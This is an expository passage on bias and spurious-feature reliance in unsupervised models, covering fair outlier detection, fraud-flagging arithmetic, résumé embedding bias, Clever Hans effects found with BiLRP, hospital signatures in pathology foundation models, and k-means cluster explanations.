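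They adjusted their datasets so that the majority was four times the size of the minority and 5% of each group were true outliers. The percentages flagged in three of these datasets were:

| Data and minority group | Ordinary autoencoder: majority, minority | FairOD: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Census records, women | 3.58, 4.33 | 4.97, 5.11 |
| Credit card customers, aged 25 or under | 4.45, 6.40 | 4.68, 6.60 |
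| Tweets, African-American dialect | 3.69, 10.15 | 4.88, 5.32 |

The repair worked well on the tweets and the census records, but the gap for young credit card customers barely narrowed, from 1.95 to 1.92 percentage points. This appears to conflict with the paper's claim that FairOD achieves parity consistently across datasets.

Fair flagging can also be nearly useless. The true outliers among the tweets were the abusive ones. A common measure of detection is the chance that a true outlier scores higher than an ordinary item, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. FairOD reached 0.57 in both groups of tweets. Rarity was a poor guide to abuse both before and after the repair.

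FairOD takes the order within each group from the original detector, so it inherits that detector's mistakes about individuals. Equal flag rates are also easiest to defend when the groups offend at equal rates, as they did by design in these datasets. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) aims instead for equal detection accuracy for people above and below 25, but presents its fix only as a toy example.

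Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) stress-tested FairOD, LOF, isolation forest and an ordinary autoencoder in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal rates of true outliers, then damaged one group's data in various ways. When they removed most of that group, FairOD performed well, but isolation forest flagged too many of those who remained, because random cuts quickly separate items in sparse regions. When the true outliers formed a tight cluster, LOF instead flagged the smaller group less, because the remaining outliers were no longer in much sparser regions than their neighbours.

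FairOD did badly in another test, where some members of the group misreported their membership and related details, breaking the group into small clusters. No detector did best in every test. Ding and colleagues point out that such patterns also arise without bad data, for instance when the category "Asian" covers several distinct populations. Correcting the records would not solve that problem.

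More accurate anomaly detectors can also be less biased. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compared methods for finding abnormalities in brain scans. The methods tended to mark healthy tissue as abnormal more often in older people, and to score men's brains as more anomalous than women's, but the most accurate methods were among the least biased. A detector that models healthy variation well should be less likely to mistake an ageing brain for a damaged one, so improving the detector may sometimes reduce bias more than adding a fairness penalty.

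### A worked case: 1,000 flags from 100,000 claims

In a hypothetical case, an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its detector scores every claim, and investigators check the 1,000 with the highest scores.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 10%. Recall, the share of frauds that the detector flags, is 20%. A random selection of 1,000 claims would contain about five frauds, so the detector is 20 times better than chance. It also sends investigators to 900 honest claimants. The overall accuracy of 98.7% is useless here, because flagging no claims would be 99.5% accurate.

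Investigators see only the top row of the table. They can calculate precision from it, but not recall, which depends on the 400 frauds nobody looked at. If the unflagged claims contained 4,900 frauds, the investigators would still find 100 frauds and 900 honest claims, but recall would be 2% and the detector would be only twice as good as chance. To distinguish these situations, the insurer has to investigate some unflagged claims, because checking flagged claims more carefully or for more years cannot reveal the difference.

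The omission matters more when the insurer reuses its findings. Suppose 5,000 of the claimants have a rare trait unrelated to fraud, so 25 of them, the usual 0.5%, are fraudulent. The trait raises their scores, and the detector flags 300 of them along with 700 of the other 95,000 claimants. Investigators find 15 frauds among the 300 and 85 among the 700. They have investigated 5.7% of the honest people with the trait and 0.65% of those without it.

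The trait makes no difference to the risk of fraud, but the insurer's records can suggest that it does. If the insurer treats every unflagged claim as honest, it will record fraud in 0.30% of claims from people with the trait and 0.09% of the others, so the trait seems to more than triple the risk. If it counts only investigated claims, the rates are 5% and 12%, and the trait seems to more than halve the risk. A supervised model trained on either set of records would learn a false link between the trait and fraud, and in the first case it would send investigators back to people with the trait.

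Equal flag rates do not make the records safe to reuse. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector does better than chance and flags both groups at the same rate, the share of true cases among the flagged people must overstate the real rate in at least one group.

It can be hard to establish what kind of model a public agency uses, because rules written by staff, a supervised model trained on past fraud, and an anomaly detector can all produce what an agency calls a risk score. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a risk profile used by DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance. The auditors, rather than DUO, used unsupervised clustering, so this is not a confirmed case of an unsupervised model choosing whom to investigate.

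The auditors' method is useful when data on protected traits is missing. It takes data on the people a system has judged, the system's outputs and a measure of bias, such as an error rate. An algorithm searches part of the data for clusters of people for whom that measure differs. The auditors then test whether the differences are statistically significant in the rest of the data, which guards against clusters that only fit noise. They still have to work out who is in a cluster and whether the difference is unjust.

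### Ranking by similarity

To rank résumés against a job advertisement, a program turns each text into an embedding and compares the lists of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for an advertisement q and a résumé x is

cos(q, x) = Σⱼ qⱼxⱼ / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each position in the lists, or coordinate, contributes one term to the sum. Suppose, unrealistically, that there are only four coordinates, and that two résumés get these contributions:

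| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Résumé B | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

A ranks above B and leads on coordinates 1, 3 and 4. Removing the contribution of any one of the three would put B ahead, so it would be arbitrary to call one of them the reason. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a coordinate usually doesn't correspond to anything as clear as "years of experience".

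A rank also depends on the other candidates. The same résumé, with a similarity of 0.82, might rank third one week and fortieth the next. If the employer interviews the top twenty, a rejected candidate who asks why needs to know both what produced the 0.82 and why twenty other people scored higher.

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested similarity rankings of résumés by changing the names to suggest different races and genders, and found that the models mostly favoured names associated with white people. These text-embedding models are only partly unsupervised, because developers typically start with a self-supervised language model and then tune it on pairs of texts that people or other models have matched. A preference for certain names could come from either stage.

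In some later experiments, chat models make decisions or give ratings instead of ranking items by similarity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models' yes-or-no decisions on résumés with male and female names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, chose yes 1.92 percentage points more often for men, and only this model favoured men significantly. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, which the paper describes as consistent with a common effect of alignment, the later training that shapes how a chat model behaves. An embedding model without that training may well behave differently, so these results are weak evidence about similarity rankings.

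*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested a copy of each résumé without a name, a comparison that would suit similarity rankings too. Adding either a male or a female name lowered one model's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised another model's rating of a well-qualified one. A test that compared only male and female names could have missed both effects.

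## How learned representations come to rely on the wrong features

A similarity ranking uses an embedding model that learned during training which items to place close together. Its developers chose the training task, but not the features the model would use to solve it. If an irrelevant feature such as a logo helps the model do the task well, the learned representation may depend heavily on that feature. Any ranking, cluster or classifier that uses the representation can then rely on the same feature.

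### Contrastive training, step by step

Contrastive training is a common form of self-supervised learning for images. SimCLR, one of the best-known methods, repeats four steps:

1. A program takes a batch of photographs and makes two altered copies of each, using random crops, colour changes and blurring.
2. The network turns each copy into an embedding, also called a vector.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.
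4. It adjusts the network so that copies of the same photograph become more similar and copies of different photographs become less similar.

For a copy i whose partner is copy j, the quantity to minimise is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

Here sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity of copies i and k, the sum covers every copy in the batch except i, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a batch contains two copies of each of two photographs, and τ is 0.1. One copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and of 0.6 and 0.5 to the copies of the other photograph. The fraction in brackets is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If training lowers the 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.997 and the loss falls to about 0.003.

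The formula contains only similarities, so any feature that helps match the copies will lower the loss. In a batch of fishing photographs, each with a different angler holding a different fish, the network can match copies by the angler's clothes or by the fish. Once it does well with the clothes, learning about the fish will lower the loss only slightly.

The alterations influence which features help a model match two copies of the same image. Random colour changes make colour a less reliable guide, and random crops favour whatever is large and central. If a person in the middle of a photograph appears in 90% of crops and a logo in the corner appears in 30%, both copies will show the person 81% of the time but the logo only 9% of the time.

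Barlow Twins, a related method, also pulls together the vectors of the two copies of a photograph. A network could do this without learning anything useful by giving every photograph the same vector. SimCLR prevents that by pushing the vectors of different photographs apart, while Barlow Twins penalizes coordinates that duplicate one another.

OpenAI trained its model CLIP on images and their captions from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. Words printed in a picture often help to identify its caption, so training tends to make CLIP represent them.

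### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

If someone rotates all of a model's vectors together, every similarity stays the same. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so

(Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb = a·b

For example, suppose a model represents two photographs as the vectors a = (5, 0) and b = (5, 10), whose dot product is 25. A rotation of about 53 degrees turns them into (3, 4) and (−5, 10), and their dot product is −15 + 40, which is again 25. Before the rotation, both photographs had a 5 on the first coordinate, and a developer might have decided that this coordinate meant "contains a fish". Afterwards one has 3 and the other −5, although the dot product, which the model uses to measure similarity, is the same.

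SimCLR's loss depends only on cosine similarities, which rotation preserves, so it can't favour one of these versions over the other. Individual coordinates may still have meanings, because networks apply some operations to each unit separately, which can favour particular directions. Cammarata's readable neurons suggest that this often happens. But a developer who wants to interpret a coordinate needs evidence about that particular coordinate, because the training objective doesn't provide any.

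### What unlabelled data cannot settle

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that data alone cannot guarantee that an unsupervised model will separate the factors behind the data. Researchers have long hoped for this separation, with one coordinate for the lighting in a photograph, for example, and another for the camera angle.

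The theorem states that if two or more independent factors generate a set of images, infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, generate the same images with the same frequencies. The proof extends the rotation argument. It first converts each factor into one that follows a standard bell curve, then rotates the factors so that every new one depends on all the old ones, and finally undoes the first conversion. The rotation preserves the distribution because a cloud of independent standard bell-curve factors is perfectly round. The old and new factors therefore fit any collection of unlabelled images, however large, equally well.

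An algorithm that finds the real factors behind the data must have an inductive bias that happens to suit the case, meaning a preference for some patterns over others before it sees any data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well.

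The theorem applies only when nothing restricts how the factors produce the images and there is no extra information, such as pairs of images known to share a factor. With such a restriction or extra information, researchers can sometimes recover the factors. A mixed representation can also be useful, because a classifier trained on it can often undo the mixing. The theorem doesn't predict which irrelevant features a particular model will pick up, so researchers need experiments to find out.

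### How BiLRP divides a similarity score

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for models that correctly rate images as similar but rely on the wrong features to do so, and reported the results in a 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, with the same main conclusions. The figures below come from the preprint.

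Most attribution methods divide a model's output among the features of one input. A similarity score depends on two inputs, and a text mark on one X-ray may matter only because the other X-ray has one too. BiLRP therefore divides the score among pairs of features, with one from each image. If Φ(x) is the vector for image x, the score is y = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), and

BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

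Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with one coordinate of the vector and works back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution and ending with a list of shares for the pixels. The symbol ⊗ means to multiply every share in the first list by every share in the second, which gives a table of pairs. BiLRP adds up the tables for all the coordinates, so nobody has to know what any one coordinate means.

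Suppose a tiny model has only two input features, the state of the lungs and a text mark, and both equal 1 in each of two X-rays. The model's first coordinate is lungs + 2 × text, and its second is just text. Both X-rays get the vector (3, 1), so their similarity is 10. BiLRP divides it like this:

| | Lungs in second X-ray | Text in second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs in first X-ray | 1 | 2 |
| Text in first X-ray | 2 | 5 |

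Half of the similarity comes from the two text marks and only a tenth from the two pairs of lungs. A real image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. To simplify this, Kauffmann and colleagues combined pixels into patches and left out contributions close to zero.

### X-rays that matched by their text marks

The first test simulated the early COVID-19 pandemic, when positive X-rays were scarce. Kauffmann and colleagues took 2,597 negative X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015. They added 535 from a public GitHub collection, 342 positive and 193 negative. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions, turned the X-rays into vectors, and a simple classifier learned to separate positive from negative.

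The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly. On the GitHub images, which were more varied and closer to real conditions, its class-balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the negatives as positive.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-positive X-rays largely through text-like marks on both images. The classifier also relied on such marks. The marks on the NIH images were usually in the upper right corner, and the classifier treated them as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub images had different marks, so the classifier often classified these images as positive.

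The 40% is a rough estimate, because the GitHub test set had only 25 negative images. The classifier got 10 of them wrong, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 59%. (The test counts also imply a class-balanced accuracy of 75.7% rather than 75.2%, a difference too small to matter.)

The makeup of the dataset also encouraged the error. All the positives came from GitHub, and 94% of the negatives in the training set came from the NIH. Labeling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would give a class-balanced accuracy of 82.1% on the test images without using any medical information. The classifier reached 88.6%, only 6.5 percentage points higher.

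A breakdown of accuracy by source would also have exposed the problem, but only if someone had recorded the sources. BiLRP required neither that record nor a classifier, but a person still had to look at the highlighted marks and recognise that they were irrelevant.

BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its use of text in images from CLIP. Several members of the team work at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute. A hospital that chose PubMedCLIP because it was trained on medical data would have had no obvious reason to test whether it read logos on photographs.

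### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They trained one classifier on each model's vectors to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and another to distinguish sixteen kinds of fish. For comparison, they used a network that had the same architecture but had learned from labels.

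Some of the photographs of garbage trucks had a text logo in the lower left corner. BiLRP showed that CLIP used it to match them, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck. To measure the effect, the team added a similar logo to every truck photograph in the test set. For the fish, they kept only the photographs that also showed a person, and weighted them so that people no longer gave away the kind of fish. The accuracies, in percent, were:

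| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on all | Fish: original | Fish: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised baseline | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is the better controlled of the two, because the photographs were identical except for the logo. Adding the logo moved CLIP from first place to second, behind the supervised baseline and barely ahead of Barlow Twins. CLIP made 78 mistakes on the 400 photographs with logos, and in 43 of them it called another vehicle a garbage truck. For the other models, fewer than 15% of the mistakes were of that kind. The preprint's supplement lists CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6% in the text and 85.0% in the table, but the models rank in the same order either way.

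All three unsupervised models matched fish photographs by the people in them, CLIP by their faces and SimCLR and Barlow Twins by their bodies. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified fish pictured with people, they chose one of the six kinds that people most often pose with more than 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the supervised baseline. But the baseline's accuracy also fell to 81.9% on fish without people, lower than on fish with people. Some of the models' drops in accuracy may therefore reflect which fish ended up in each subset, though this is unlikely to fully explain a drop as large as the 7.5 points for Barlow Twins.

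### An inspection system that failed on cleaner images

Anomaly detectors can have the same fault. A factory that wants to find damaged products usually has many photographs of good ones and few of each possible defect, so it can fit a detector to the good ones and flag whatever looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this on MVTec-AD, a public set of product photographs. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new image x with the stored images uⱼ of good products, pixel by pixel:

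s(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

The soft minimum gives most weight to the closest stored images. D2Neighbors did well on five of the fifteen product types (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), and the rest of the test used only those five. D2Neighbors's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92.

An attribution method showed that the pixels containing the defect contributed most to the scores, but part of each score came from fine detail all over the image, such as the grain of the wood or the hairs of a toothbrush. Much of this detail came from a crude method of shrinking the photographs, which left them slightly jagged. The team then simulated a software update that shrank new photographs with a better, smoother method. D2Neighbors' F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

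A made-up example shows how better images can cause a model to miss defects. Suppose jagged detail in the new image adds 15 to the score, jagged detail in the stored images adds another 15, and a defect adds 20. Good products score 30 and defective ones score 50, so the factory sets the alarm at 40. An update then removes the jagged detail from new images only. Defective products now score 35, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

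PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. It did worst on toothbrushes, falling from 0.89 to 0.64. D2Neighbors fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on wood but only from 0.92 to 0.91 on pills. A factory could probably recover some of the loss by resetting the alarm threshold, but it would first have to notice that a change in image software had affected its detector.

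### Repairs to the models

Once Kauffmann and colleagues knew which features were at fault, they could remove them from the models without retraining from scratch. In CLIP, the truck classifier's starting model, they deleted the few feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. (A feature map records where in an image some pattern occurs.) With five maps deleted, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on the trucks with logos. Deleting one map recovered most of the accuracy lost to the logos, but deleting twenty cut accuracy to 81.2% on both sets, presumably because it also removed useful features.

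The researchers added a layer to the anomaly detectors that blurred every image, in training and afterwards. With this layer, D2Neighbors had an F1 score of 0.94 before the simulated update and 0.93 after it, and PatchCore had 0.97 before and 0.96 after. Blurring even improved PatchCore on the original images.

These are good results, but the team tested each repair against the change that had exposed the fault. Blurring an image might also hide a hairline crack, and a version of CLIP that cannot recognize text would be a poor choice for sorting photographs of shop signs. The preprint gives no repair results for PubMedCLIP, where a mistake would matter most, or for the models that matched photographs of fish by the people in them.

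### Is the learning method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come less from the data than from inductive biases in the models and their training. If so, collecting more data of the same kind may not help.

The fish photographs suggest that the training method is at fault, not the data. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised baseline all learned from ImageNet and share an architecture, but only the supervised network concentrated on the fish. Random cropping probably explains the difference, since SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching crops of the same picture, and an angler in the middle is enough to match two crops. Adding a blur to the anomaly detectors fixed them without any new photographs, which also suggests that the method was the problem.

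The comparison between CLIP and SimCLR is weaker evidence. CLIP learned from internet images with captions, so it differs from SimCLR in both data and training method, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A direct test would involve training the same method on several datasets and several methods on the same dataset. The X-ray case is even more doubtful, because the way the team combined images from two sources strongly favoured a classifier that recognised the source.

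The claim is most convincing as an explanation of which features a model represents strongly. Whether those features do any harm depends on the data. CLIP's ability to read would not have affected the truck classifier if logos had been equally common on all eight kinds of truck.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans. The scans are enormous, so software cuts them into small patches. A pathology foundation model is a large network trained, usually by self-supervision, to turn these patches into vectors. Developers then train smaller diagnostic models on the vectors. But laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, so each laboratory's images have distinctive features unrelated to disease.

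In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine of these models. Simple classifiers identified which of two Dutch hospitals a patch came from with almost perfect accuracy. For most models, they were also right more than 90% of the time with patches from five other sources. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all images to a common standard, lowered accuracy only slightly.

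A representation can contain the hospital without giving it much weight. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured its weight by looking at each patch's k nearest neighbours. If yᵢ is the cancer type of patch i and cᵢ its hospital or other source, their robustness index is

Rₖ = (number of neighbours with yⱼ = yᵢ) / (number of neighbours with cⱼ = cᵢ)

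with both numbers added up over all patches. They set k to 50 and used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five sources. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, which means that its neighbours shared a cancer type more often than a source. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of Phikon, the model it was meant to improve on. A classifier using Phikon-v2's vectors identified the source with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

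Because the index is a ratio, a model that captures both cancer type and source poorly can score the same as one that captures both well. If 10 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 10 share the source, the index is 1, just as it is when both numbers are 40.

The effect on clustering can be large. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, ran k-means on Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph-node patches, some containing cancer that had spread, from five Dutch medical centres. They compared the clusters with each patch's centre and cancer status using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.46 for centre and 0.00 for cancer status. Three centres that used the same type of scanner merged into one group. A researcher without these records could easily have mistaken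 differences between scanners for new tumour subtypes.

The largest comparison is PathoROB, a set of tests that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models they tested had robustness problems, and BIFOLD reports that the source hospital could be predicted from the models' vectors with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised robustness index and that those with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). This is some evidence that the amount of training data matters, although models with more data often differ in size and design too.

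Aignostics, a company that took part in PathoROB, sells its own pathology technology and uses the benchmark to promote its newest model. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the company, since de Jong and colleagues had already found the same weakness in a smaller study.

### What a hospital signature does to a diagnosis

A hospital signature is most harmful when the hospital and the diagnosis are correlated in the training data. This can easily happen, for example when a specialist cancer centre supplies most of the tumours and a general hospital supplies most of the healthy tissue.

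In a 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues built training sets in which hospital and tissue type were increasingly correlated. In the most extreme set, all 15,000 tumour patches came from one hospital and all 15,000 normal patches from the other. They then tested the classifiers on patches with the hospitals swapped. Accuracy was above 90% with a balanced training set but below 50%, worse than guessing, with the extreme one, so the classifiers must have been relying on the hospital more than the tissue. Accuracy had already dropped noticeably when one hospital supplied 83% of the tumour patches. Stain normalisation helped, but accuracy in the extreme case stayed below chance.

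Some errors depend on the hospital even without such an arrangement. De Jong and colleagues examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type, and checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital made no difference, one in five would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The PathoROB paper also describes a clearly malignant patch that a model classified as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

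Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, found that errors on single patches often do not cancel out across a whole slide, which is what a diagnosis normally rests on. They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides, measuring it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. If two hospitals supply equal numbers of slides, and 75% of one's slides and 25% of the other's show cancer, V is 0.5. The test slides always had a V of 0. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as V rose in training.

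Carretero and colleagues summarised each model by its average accuracy over the whole range of V, where guessing would score about 50. CONCH, which learned from images and text, averaged 85.0 with one common way of combining patches, and KAIKO, which learned from images alone, averaged 67.3. But a weak hospital signature did not guarantee a good result. KEEP, another image-and-text model, had one of the weakest signatures and KAIKO had the strongest, yet KEEP scored 54.8 on the breast cancer dataset CAMELYON16 and KAIKO scored 61.6.

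These studies deliberately created or selected the overlap between hospital and diagnosis, and none followed patients. They show that a diagnostic model can fail in this way, but not how often models in use fail like this.

### Attempts to remove the signature

ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the vectors, then reverses those changes. Carretero and colleagues tried it in 48 combinations of model, dataset and method of combining patches. It improved the result in 14 and worsened it in 34, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. It often helped on CAMELYON16 but nearly always hurt on another set of breast cancer slides. One likely reason is that a hospital's average vector also reflects its patients, so correcting for the hospital can remove some of the information about disease. PathoROB's developers had more success with such corrections,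 but the published version of their study (2026) concludes that the risk of serious errors remains.

Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the pathology company Waiv, trained ten foundation models further. All ten improved, and the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. When they repeated the k-means test on Phikon-v2, the clusters' agreement with the medical centre fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with the presence of cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had been part of the extra training, so the improvement was not limited to hospitals included in it.

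Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% gain in performance, but that figure comes from the models' rankings against one another. The underlying scores rose much less, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of slide-level tasks. The older Phikon model remained weak, with an index of 0.24 on the lymph-node patches. The researchers also did not train diagnostic models on data where hospital and diagnosis overlap, the test KEEP did badly on despite its weak hospital signature.

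## Methods for explaining why an item was grouped or scored as it was

BiLRP explains why a model rated two images as similar. Other methods explain why an item landed in a cluster, why it got a high anomaly score, or what a single representation depends on. Most belong to one of four families:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The fitted model and one item | Each feature's share of the item's score | The shares depend on what the item is compared with |
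| Surrogate model or rules | The items and their cluster numbers | A classifier or short rules that imitate the grouping | The imitation may use different features from the model |
| Threshold tree | The items and the number of clusters | A new grouping made of cuts on single features | The groups are often looser, and the features may mean nothing to a reader |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network's activity on a lot of data | Thousands of features, with few active for any one item | Another run may find many different features |

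Hu and colleagues also include methods that pick out readable features before clustering. These methods can shorten a later explanation, but they don't explain why an item was grouped as it was.

### Dividing a k-means assignment among the features

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, rewrite a finished k-means model as a small neural network, without retraining it, and then divide the network's output among the features. If μ is the centre of an item's own cluster and μₖ the centre of a rival cluster, the network has two layers:

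hₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ, where wₖ = 2(μ − μₖ) and bₖ = ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ‖²

f = minₖ hₖ

The first layer subtracts the item's squared distance to its own centre from its squared distance to each rival centre. The second layer outputs the smallest of these margins, f. A positive f means that the item's own centre is the nearest, so the network assigns every item exactly as k-means does.

In the earlier example of the lender's four people, with income in thousands of euros, A is 25 and earns 30. The centre of A's group is (25.5, 40), and the other centre is (60.5, 41). A's squared distances to these centres are 100.25 and 1,381.25, so the margin is 1,281. The weights are −70 for age and −2 for income.

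To divide the margin, Kauffmann and colleagues measure each feature from the midpoint between the two centres, here (43, 40.5), and multiply by its weight. Age contributes (25 − 43) × (−70) = 1,260, and income contributes (30 − 40.5) × (−2) = 21. The same calculation for C, who is 26 and earns 50, gives income a negative share, because C's income is slightly closer to the other group's centre:

| | Age | Income | Margin |
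|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,260 | 21 | 1,281 |
| C | 1,190 | −19 | 1,171 |

Measuring A's age and income from the midpoint removes the constant b and keeps the shares the same if someone counts age from 18 instead of from birth. If the lender instead multiplied the raw age and income by their weights, age would contribute −1,750, income −60, and b the remaining 3,091. A's age would then seem to have counted against the assignment, when it was nearly the whole reason for it.

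With two clusters, these shares are also Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features' actual values could replace their reference values, which here are the values at the midpoint.

With more than two clusters, the margin depends on several comparisons. The method gives the closest rivals the most weight, in proportion to exp(−βhₖ), where hₖ is the margin against rival k and 1/β is the average margin in the data. Suppose A's margin is 1,281 against the nearer rival and 2,562 against a third cluster, and the average margin is also 1,281. The method then assigns 73% of the 1,281 to the nearer rival and 27% to the farther one, and divides each part among the features separately.

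The attribution describes the model accurately, but the model may still be a bad one. When the lender measures income in euros, k-means puts A with B, and the same method gives income a share of 420,000,000 and age a share of 36. Each explanation is accurate for its own model, but neither helps the lender choose between the models. A manager who expected groups based on income would at least notice that the first model had used age.

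An organisation may also want to explain a whole cluster. In *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) did this for clusters of US stock market trading days. They described each trading day between 1992 and 2012 by 45 correlations between ten industrial sectors, and used k-means to sort the days into eight clusters. They then used Kauffmann and colleagues' method to calculate how much each correlation contributed to each day's assignment.

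Wand and colleagues found that a few extreme days distorted the average shares, so they tried the median share and a count of how often each correlation had the largest share of the day. They preferred the count because it usually produced a clearer and shorter list. Some correlations on the list mattered because they differed from the same correlations in other clusters, even though they were not unusually strong or weak in their own. A table of cluster averages would not have made this obvious.

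### Attribution for embeddings and anomaly scores

If k-means groups documents by their embeddings, the same method divides the margin among coordinates that mean nothing to a reader. Kauffmann and colleagues solved this problem for messages from 20 internet newsgroups. They represented each message by the average of its words' embeddings. Because each word contributes separately to that average, they could divide each coordinate's share among the words.

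The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.32, compared with 0.45 for a version that kept the assignments fixed to the true newsgroups. But two messages from different newsgroups shared a cluster because of words such as "version", "DOS" and "windows". Another pair both used physics terms, although one message was about Mercury's motion and the other about morality. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these matches are sensible and that the low index alone would be a poor reason to reject the clusters.

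That is fair, since newsgroups are only one way to sort messages. But the evidence is a handful of selected messages, and most readers can find a theme in a few highlighted words. To defend the clusters, a developer would need to check a random sample, including messages whose highlighted words seem to have nothing in common.

A representation on its own poses a different problem, because it has many outputs and no obvious one to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, turn the outputs into a single number. If f(x) is the representation of the item to explain, they define

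g(x̃) = f(x)·f(x̃)

for any input x̃, and apply an ordinary attribution method to g at the point x̃ = x. The item's own coordinates act as weights, so a coordinate equal to zero contributes nothing. Rotating all the representations leaves g unchanged, which means that the explanation doesn't depend on what any single coordinate stands for.

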